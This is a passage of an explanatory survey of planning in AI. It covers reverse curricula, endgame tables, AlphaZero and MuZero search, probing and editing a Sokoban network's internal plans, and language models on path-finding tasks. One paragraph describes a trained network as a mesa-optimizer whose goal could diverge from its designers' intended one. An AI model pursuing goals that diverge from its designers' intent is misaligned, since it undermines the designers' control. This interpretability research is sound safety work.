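*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) used this to teach a simulated robot arm to fit a ring over a peg and to turn a key in a lock. The arm got a reward only for finishing the task. A reward for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg teaches the arm to leave the ring beside the peg.

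The program places the arm in the finished position and moves it at random for 50 time steps. It uses some of the positions the arm passes through as new starting points and trains a policy to reach the goal from them. It then keeps the starting points from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, moves the arm at random from those, and repeats the process. Starting points with a lower success rate give the policy too little reward to learn from, and the policy has already mastered those with a higher one.

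When Florensa and colleagues instead trained from starting points spread evenly around the goal, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. These successes came from positions where the task was nearly done. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from many distant positions. Expanding outward without selecting starting points of medium difficulty also helped, but the arm learned more slowly.

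This method doesn't need a rule for reversing actions, but the random movements must lead to places the arm can return from. Florensa and colleagues therefore assume that the goal and all the relevant starting points can be reached from one another. A game where the player falls off ledges or uses up keys would break that assumption.

A recorded demonstration avoids this problem. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent to play an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one successful game and started the agent near its end. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on, the program moved the start a little earlier. The moves didn't have to be reversible, because every starting point came from a game played forward, and the rest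 of that game showed that a good score was possible from there. Researchers have since used similar curricula to train language models.

Salimans and Chen explain the saving with a cliff walk, in which one of two actions at each step is fatal and the only reward comes at the end. If the walk is 20 steps long, random play needs on the order of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, to find the reward. An agent that starts one step from the end, then moves its starting point back a step at a time, has only one new choice to learn at each stage, so it needs on the order of 20² steps in total, or 400.

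Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration and 41,098 for the best earlier agent they list. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature they had not known about. Training took 128 GPUs two weeks, so they could not repeat it to see how reliable the method was.

The agent also did poorly when it left the recorded route. When the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to about 10,000. The method did much worse on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) addresses the narrow range of starting points with a second stage. After moving the start back along a few demonstrations, it trains the policy from a gradually wider range of initial states.

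All three methods must be able to start the learner from chosen states. This is easy with a simulator or a saved game, but with a physical robot, someone would have to put the key partway into the lock again before each attempt. Salimans and Chen acknowledge that agents trained to imitate a demonstration generally need less control over the environment, since they can begin every attempt at the normal start.

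## Board games: endgame tables, AlphaZero and search at move time

Unlike a Rubik's Cube, which has one solved state and no opponent, a board game has many finished positions, and the two players want different ones. A program that works backward from the end of a game therefore has to allow for every reply the opponent could make.

### Working back from checkmate

Suppose White has a king and a queen against Black's lone king. Black's king stands on d8, at the edge of the board. The white queen gives check from d7, and the white king on c6 protects the queen. Black has no way out, so this is checkmate. A program can work back from it one move at a time:

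1. It takes back White's last move. The queen could have come from g7, so with the queen on g7 and White to move, White wins in one move.
2. It takes back Black's move before that. The black king could have come from c8, where its only other legal move was to b8, and there the queen would have given checkmate from b7. Both moves lose, so with the king on c8 and Black to move, Black loses in two moves (counting each side's moves separately).
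3. It takes back another White move. The white king could have come from c5, so White wins from that position in three.

The program marks a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black. It marks a position with Black to move as lost only if every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for White. The program continues until it can mark no more positions. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

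Chess programmers build endgame tables by retrograde analysis, a form of backward induction, which solves a game from its last decision to its first. Bellman proposed in 1965 that this method could solve endgames in chess and checkers. An endgame table gives the outcome of every position with certain pieces, so a program that reaches one of these positions can look up its move instead of searching. The table for king and queen against king has about 37,000 positions, counting rotations and mirror images once. If White has the queen and can win, it needs at most ten moves to force checkmate.

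Like HSPr's spurious states, some positions in such a table may be impossible to reach from the start of a game. They take up storage but do no other harm, because a position's value depends only on the positions that can follow it.

### Solving checkers from both ends

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that checkers on the 8 × 8 board is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the proof combined backward and forward search.

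The backward search began with the 120 positions that have one piece on the board, then covered the 6,972 with two pieces, the 261,224 with three, and so on up to ten. A capture always led to a position with fewer pieces, which the program had already solved. The finished databases held 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. The first eight-piece databases took seven years to compute and were finished in 1996. When the team restarted in 2001, computers had improved so much that the same calculation took a month.

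These databases cover only about one checkers position in 13 million, but games reach the covered positions quickly because a player who can capture must do so.

The forward search started from the opening. One program kept track of the proof and chose which positions to settle next, and other programs searched from them, often until they reached the databases. The results then passed back up the tree towards the opening.

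The proof could ignore most of the tree. In one opening, Black moves a piece from square 9 to square 13. One of White's seven replies leads to a draw, and the search showed that each of the other six gives Black at least a draw. White therefore can't do better than a draw, and the proof didn't need to determine whether any of those six replies loses. Because of shortcuts like this, the proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

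Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. Without the databases, it would have had to examine about 10²¹, even on very optimistic assumptions. Databases for the whole game would have needed 5 × 10²⁰ entries. Meeting in the middle reduced the work by a factor of millions, much more than in the earlier two-ended example.

Much of the forward search still turned out to be unnecessary. The programs searched from 15.1 million positions, but the smallest proof they could extract used 3.3 million of them. The result is a weak solution, meaning a strategy that never loses from the opening. It doesn't give the outcome of every position, and it may not show how to win after an opponent's mistake.

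### How far endgame tables reach in chess

Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, and checkers has about the square root of that number. Chess players also don't have to capture, so most of the 32 pieces can stay on the board for a long time.

Complete chess endgame tables exist only for positions with seven or fewer pieces. In 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free seven-piece set, which revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The set covers 424 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes. Eight-piece tables would cover about 90 times as many positions and need an estimated 2,000 terabytes.

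In 2025, Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas built part of the eight-piece set for the free chess site Lichess. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that they make up about half of those in real games. One came up in the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish convincingly that Black had only one move that drew, and the new table confirms this.

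IRL Chess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports a position in the new table that takes 584 moves to win. The win is theoretical, because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. De Man, who posts as syzygy, has written a program that could in principle build the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware, but does not expect anyone to complete the set before the end of 2030 (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*).

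### Playing forward, then passing the result back

A program has to rely on estimates instead of exact values for most of a chess game and nearly all of a game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned its estimates by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules but no human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

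Each training game runs forward from an empty board to the end. The result then becomes the value target for every position, from the point of view of the player to move. If Black wins after 200 moves, the 100 positions in which Black was to move get a target of +1, and the 100 in which White was to move get −1. This is an undiscounted Monte Carlo return, so the opening positions get the full result as their target as soon as the game ends.

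These targets are noisy, since a strong opening move gets −1 if the player later blunders and loses. But AlphaGo Zero could average over the 4.9 million games of its first training run, which lasted three days.

The network also learns from the search that chose each move. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the game's result and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. The first term pulls the estimate towards the result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

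### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

The search itself is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the present position and moves down the tree. At each position s, it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the sum is the total number of tries for all moves b from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network gives it a high probability and few simulations have tried it.

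Suppose c is 1 and the search has run nine simulations from a position with three moves.

| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

**Selection.** The tenth simulation picks B, although A has the higher average, because the search has tried B less often. The opponent now has two replies, X and Y. The search has tried X once, with a value of −0.05 for the opponent, and the network gives X a probability of 0.6, so X's score is −0.05 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.25. Y is untried and has a probability of 0.4, so its score is 0 + 0.4 × 1/1 = 0.40, and the simulation picks Y.

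**Expansion and evaluation.** The position after Y is new, so the program adds it to the tree and runs the network, which estimates the position's value at 0.45 for the program.

**Backup.** The program carries this value back along the path. Y now has one visit and an average of −0.45 for the opponent. B has three visits, and its average rises from 0.15 to (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.25. In the next simulation, B scores 0.49 and A scores 0.43, so the search selects B again.

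Silver and colleagues call the backup a "backward pass". In training, the program runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and each simulation ends with a backward pass. The finished program searches the same way in a match, so its inference runs both forward and backward.

These passes change only the numbers stored in the tree, not the network's weights. Retrograde analysis starts from finished games, whereas a simulation usually stops in the middle of a game and sends back an estimated value.

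### Training the search into the network

After the tenth simulation, the search has tried A six times, B three times and C once. If it stopped there, its probabilities π could be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network's probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so training would slightly raise its probability for A and slightly lower its probability for C. In a similar position later, the network's probabilities would start closer to the search's, and the search could use its simulations on better moves.

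Researchers call this amortization. A program runs a long calculation many times during training, and a network learns to approximate the answers in a single step. An endgame table is also computed in advance, but it stores an exact answer for each position. A network can give answers for positions that were not in its training data, but those answers may be wrong.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which search improves the training targets and training on them improves future search. DeepMind (2017) said that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher".

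AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a match against Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-designed evaluation rules. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. A well-trained network can therefore replace a great deal of search, though AlphaZero still searched before every move.

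### MuZero searches without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, the next program in the series, learns a forward model instead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. The first turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state.

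Training only requires the model to predict the right rewards, values and moves after up to five imagined steps, so the hidden state does not have to contain enough information to redraw the board or screen.

Atari games give rewards along the way, so MuZero's backups include them. Suppose a simulation predicts a reward of 0, then a reward of 1, and stops at a state with an estimated value of 5. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the value passed back to the first action is 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 5, or about 5.97. MuZero uses no discount in board games, where the only reward is the final result.

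MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, searched positions from old games again with the latest network to get better training targets. Like Dyna, it learned more from each real step. With the same amount of play, its median score was 731% of the human testers' level, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent.

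### How much the search adds

AlphaGo Zero's network can play without search by choosing the move with the highest probability. Silver and colleagues measured how much search helps using Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, the same network scored 5,185.

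This gap leaves out part of what search contributed, because the network had itself learned from millions of searches. To separate search's role in training from its role at move time, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained versions of MuZero that searched only at certain stages. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small 9 × 9 board. A score of 0% matches an untrained policy, and 100% matches the full MuZero.

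| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and also when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the network better targets and led the agent into more useful situations to learn from. At test time, search made a large difference only in 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

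Agents also learned reasonably well when their training search looked only two steps ahead, even in Sokoban and Go. Longer searches at test time helped little, and replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median score by only about two points.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and it played well even when it followed its policy alone. They suggest that its model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

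Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that looked at every action in turn instead of concentrating on those the policy favoured. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. They attribute this to poor value estimates for actions the policy rarely took, since the agent had little experience of what followed them. A forward search can therefore make play worse by finding states whose values the network overestimates.

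Search only partly made up for a lack of relevant training in new settings. Agents trained on a few mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man did better in unfamiliar mazes when they searched with the simulator, but they remained well below the level they would have reached by training on those mazes directly.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far amortization can go in chess. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion examples. This would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted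 chance of winning.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It cannot have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. The table compares it with other programs in a separate tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

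| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no search | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, values only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

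The transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, but it was about 400 points weaker than the Stockfish searches it had learned from. With search, AlphaZero and Leela were each more than 400 points stronger than the better of their two searchless versions. The programs differ in their training and in how much of the game so far they receive as input, so comparisons within one program are the most reliable.

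The transformer did worse on Lichess against other programs than against people, and its rating against programs was also 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons: the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, and programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer had trouble finishing games. Its training data valued every forced win at 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so training didn't favor the quicker one. The network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. A discount factor would have given the quicker win a higher value. Ruoss and colleagues instead used Stockfish to choose the move when the best five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, so the program still relied on search to finish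 some games.

### Search outside a language model, or written out in its text

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, put search back in two ways. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model has the architecture of a language model but was trained only on text records of board games. Given a chess position, it can write out legal moves with their estimated chances of winning, as well as the position that follows a move. It got the next position right 99.6% of the time even on random boards that would never occur in normal play.

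In the "external" version, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for the moves, values and next positions. As with MuZero, the search has no separate copy of the chess rules. Its estimated chess rating rose with the number of simulations:

- no search: 2,923
- 100 simulations: 2,988
- 500 simulations: 3,131
- 2,000 simulations: 3,209

The gains shrank as the search grew, and each doubling beyond 250 simulations added roughly 25 to 50 points. The ratings also don't account for time. Schultz and colleagues calibrated them against fast games, but the version with search is too slow to play at that pace.

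In the "internal" version, the model writes out the search itself. Schultz and colleagues trained it on text versions of search trees whose positions Stockfish had evaluated. The model lists promising moves, writes out and evaluates the resulting positions, then carries the results back to the starting position to choose a move. In one example, its first choice was a move to d6, but after following its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

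The model writes this text from first token to last, but in the later tokens it works backward, using the values of imagined positions to evaluate the present one. It followed the requested tree shape 99.6% of the time. It played better when it wrote larger trees, up to the largest tested, which looked two moves deep and considered four moves at each position.

Both versions depend on a strong chess program for their training values. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design good value functions for general conversation, where a model has no equivalent of Stockfish to learn from.

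## A Sokoban-playing network that plans from both ends

A neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan forward from the boxes it has to move and backward from the places they have to go. Its designers did not build a tree search around it, as AlphaZero's and MuZero's did, or train it on examples of searches, as Schultz and colleagues did so that their model could write out a search.

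### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, but the player cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block off the rest of the level. Most levels in the experiments below have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board.

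*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM"), a network for such puzzles. Its memory is laid out like the board. The standard version has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its neighbours with a summary of the whole board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its memory from one move to the next.

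The training was model-free, which means that nobody gave the network a model of the game or trained a separate one for it. The network outputs a probability π for each move and an estimate v of the total reward to come. After the agent has played, the training program changes the weights in the direction

(G − v) × ∇ log π(a)

where a is the move the agent made, G is the return that followed (partly estimated, as in an n-step return) and ∇ log π(a) is the change in weights that makes the move more likely. If the network expected 6 and the return was 9, the move becomes more likely. If the return was 4, it becomes less likely. The rewards were 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, with a penalty of 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small penalty for every step.

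After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, a network designed to simulate rollouts solved 84%, and one designed to imitate repeated Bellman backups solved 56%.

### What the network does with extra time

Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The network kept running during these "thinking steps", and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. They took this as a sign of planning, because a planner should do better with more time.

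Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and found why the thinking steps helped. In levels that the agent could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Such a push earns an immediate reward but can make the level unsolvable.

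The agent also gains thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty, and standing still replaced much of the circling.

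All of this evidence is behavioural, and a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. To find out whether the network represents a plan, researchers had to look at its memory.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues guessed that the network might store a plan as facts about individual squares. They looked for two such facts:

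- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and if so from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and if so in which direction

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 levels and labelled the squares afterwards.

They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. A linear probe is a simple classifier. For each answer k, it multiplies the numbers g stored at a square by a list of weights w_k and adds up the results to get a score, w_k · g. It predicts the answer with the highest score. Suppose a square had only two numbers, 0.8 and −0.2, and the weights were (3, 1) for "up" and (−1, 2) for "never". "Up" would score 2.2 and "never" −1.2, so the probe would predict "up". Each real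 probe used all 32 numbers at a square and had 160 weights.

For box pushes, the probes on the second layer had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. For the agent's own steps, the scores were about 0.82. Probes given only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0 for three directions and at most 0.31 for the fourth. Also giving the probes the eight surrounding squares improved the board probes much more than the memory probes, so most of the information about a square's future was stored at that square.

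The network's plan seems to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained much larger probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes that read the board.

### Routes that grow from boxes and targets

Bush and colleagues read the probes after every tick to see how the map filled in. Some lines of arrows grew from a box towards a target, others grew from a target back towards a box, and in some levels two such lines met and formed a complete route. The network often extended several routes in a single tick, whereas most standard planners expand one node at a time.

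Some early routes were impossible, like the spurious states in HSPr's backward search. A route might require the agent to stand behind a box on a square it could not reach. In later ticks, the network usually replaced such a route with a longer one that worked. In one level, its first map sent two boxes to the same target. One of them could not reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the map sent the other box elsewhere.

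Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see and present the examples as qualitative evidence. They also measured the effect of distance. In this test, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a reward but blocks the corridor. If the network works back from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer.

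| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The maps showed why. In the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far end during the thinking steps. When the path reached the entrance, the map changed, and the agent pushed the first box out of the way instead.

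### Changing the map to change the moves

A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also warns that a powerful probe can learn to work out the answer itself. The Sokoban probes had only 160 weights, which gave them little capacity to do this, and the comparison with probes that read the board also guards against it. But neither precaution shows that the network uses the map to choose its moves.

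Bush and colleagues therefore edited the map. To make the probe predict "never" for a square, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the numbers stored there. In the two-number example, (0.8, −0.2) becomes (−0.2, 1.8). "Up" now scores 1.2 and "never" scores 3.8, so the prediction changes to "never".

The researchers used 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers used the trained probes' weights to write "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained, random probes.

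| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random probes. Disturbing the short route is therefore sometimes enough to make the agent take the other route. The result is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

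Edits could also improve the agent's play. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of another 200 corridor levels. Writing an arrow at the corridor entrance, as if the backward route had already reached it, let the agent solve many of them immediately. The edit supplied the missing part of the plan and had the same effect as extra time, which is strong evidence that the probes found more than a correlation.

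Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on hard standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the box map changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if success in any one of the three other directions was enough. Editing the agent's map worked in at most 21% of cases, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' levels.

### The weights that extend a route

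In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 that represent future movement. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

They checked these labels by erasing what the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. Direct edits to the box channels changed the agent's action in 86% of cases. Edits to the agent's channels changed it in 53%, because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing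 a box. This may explain why Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's path worked so well, since in their levels the agent was walking to the boxes.

The routes grow through kernels, small grids of weights that determine how a number at one square affects the squares around it. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is on square 7, so it has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network first marks "right" on squares 1 and 6. A forward kernel copies the mark one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. If each copy took one round, squares 2 and 5 would be marked after the first round and squares 3 and 4 after the second, which completes the route. The forward kernel alone, starting from square 1, would need five rounds.

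Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot go straight. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing into them.

The same kernels can also undo a route. In one large level, a line growing back from a target reached a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the line and erased its last few steps, and the network found another route. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced that number to be positive, the line stayed and the finished plan went straight through the wall.

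If a box has two possible routes, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains active. Removing the connections between the channels left both routes active. The researchers found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points.

The two groups used different methods on separately trained networks, and both found that the network stores a map of future movements, that the map guides its actions, and that the map grows from both ends. They differ on how good the probes are. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan, so edits based on the probes were less effective than direct edits to the channels.

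### Search or pattern completion?

One could object that the network only completes patterns, drawing lines between boxes and targets because finished solutions contain such lines. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves doubted in 2024 that it was searching, which they defined as producing several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded with low confidence that DRC did not do this, because they could not find a stored value for each plan. The benefit of thinking time also did not depend on how many states an A* search had to expand.

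In later work, they found competing routes in memory at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them, which answers part of this objection. But the choice is cruder than in AlphaZero's tree search. The path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

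Each step is a kind of pattern completion, since a kernel only extends a line to a nearby square. DRC repeats that step, erases lines that fail and chooses between those that remain, which amounts to searching for a route. It needs more time for longer corridors, which would not be expected of a network that recognised whole solutions at once. The process also works in some unfamiliar settings. Bush and colleagues found that it still drew routes from boxes to targets in levels that did not contain the agent.

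After Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to boards of any size, it solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions. It also failed on simple zigzag corridors in grids of 16 × 16 or more, however long it ran. Multiplying its kernels by 1.2 later let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25, so the network had learned a usable method, but its signals were too weak for such long routes.

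Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. This matters for AI safety because such a system's goal could differ from the one its designers intended. In DRC the difference is harmless. Training penalised every step, but the path channels contain no such penalty.

### Why Sokoban suits both directions

Bush and colleagues conclude that an agent may do better if it can learn a way of planning that fits its environment than if its designers impose a general-purpose search. They do not recommend that designers use bidirectional search more widely. Sokoban suits it unusually well, because the obvious choice is to plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In many other environments, it is hard to say which states a planner should start from at either end.

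Working backward does not always help, even in Sokoban. The backward planner FDr did far worse on it than the forward planner Fast Downward. FDr had to work back through conditions on the whole board, whereas DRC draws a route for each box and resolves conflicts as it goes, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

It is also unclear how widely such planning occurs. Bush and colleagues found similar maps in DRC networks of other sizes and in a Sokoban network without recurrence, where the plan developed from layer to layer. They have only preliminary results for a second game, a simple version of Pac-Man. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in model-free agents that forage in an open-ended simulated world, but does not show that they plan from both ends.

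DRC fits only the first half of the formula "backward in training, forward at inference". In training, the agent played forward and the program passed reward back to earlier moves. At inference, the network plans both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, though it was never explicitly trained to start from the targets.

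## Language models asked to plan in each direction

The Sokoban network learned on its own to plan from both ends. Researchers can choose the direction for a language model by training it on plans written from the start or from the goal, or by asking for either order in the prompt. The choice matters because an autoregressive model commits to the first step it writes before writing the others.

### A path with only one way back

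Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task to isolate this problem. Several arms lead out from one centre node, and the model must write the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. Suppose the centre is node 7 and there are three arms:

- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3
- 7 → 25 → 8 → 31
- 7 → 18 → 5 → 22

The model receives the nine connections as pairs in random order, such as "8, 31" and "7, 12", followed by the start (7) and the goal (31). The correct answer is 7, 25, 8, 31.

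Three nodes follow 7, and the pairs that contain 7 don't show which of the three leads to 31, so a model planning forward has to guess the first step unless it looks ahead. A model planning backward has no choices to make, because only 8 leads to 31, only 25 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 25.

A graph G(d, l) has d arms, and each path has l nodes, including the centre, so the example is G(3, 4). For each shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs with randomly numbered nodes, then tested them on new graphs of that shape. The table gives the share of paths that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, got entirely right.

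| Graph | Trained to write the path forward | Trained to write it in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| G(2, 5) | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| G(2, 20) | 49.2% | 99.9% |
| G(5, 5) | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| G(10, 5) | 10.3% | 99.8% |
| G(20, 5) | 3.5% | 99.9% |

In the forward direction, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. A small transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, gave similar results, except that neither could learn G(20, 5) in either direction. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level results for forward paths.

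### How the first step goes unlearned

Language models normally train by "teacher forcing", which supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position. When the model has to predict 8 in the example, its input already includes 7 and 25, so it can find the pair that begins with 25 and copy the other number. The same rule gives 31 after 8, and it never uses the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

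The rule works for every node except the first one after the centre. Once the model has learned the rule, only that node's token can still train it to trace the path back from the goal, and a nearly correct procedure gets no partial credit. If the model had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, it would have to find the one right combination among 10,000.

Two tests support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started the trained models on a random arm, the models followed it to the end almost every time, except on G(20, 5), whether or not it led to the goal. They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it still guessed. So the first step is hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

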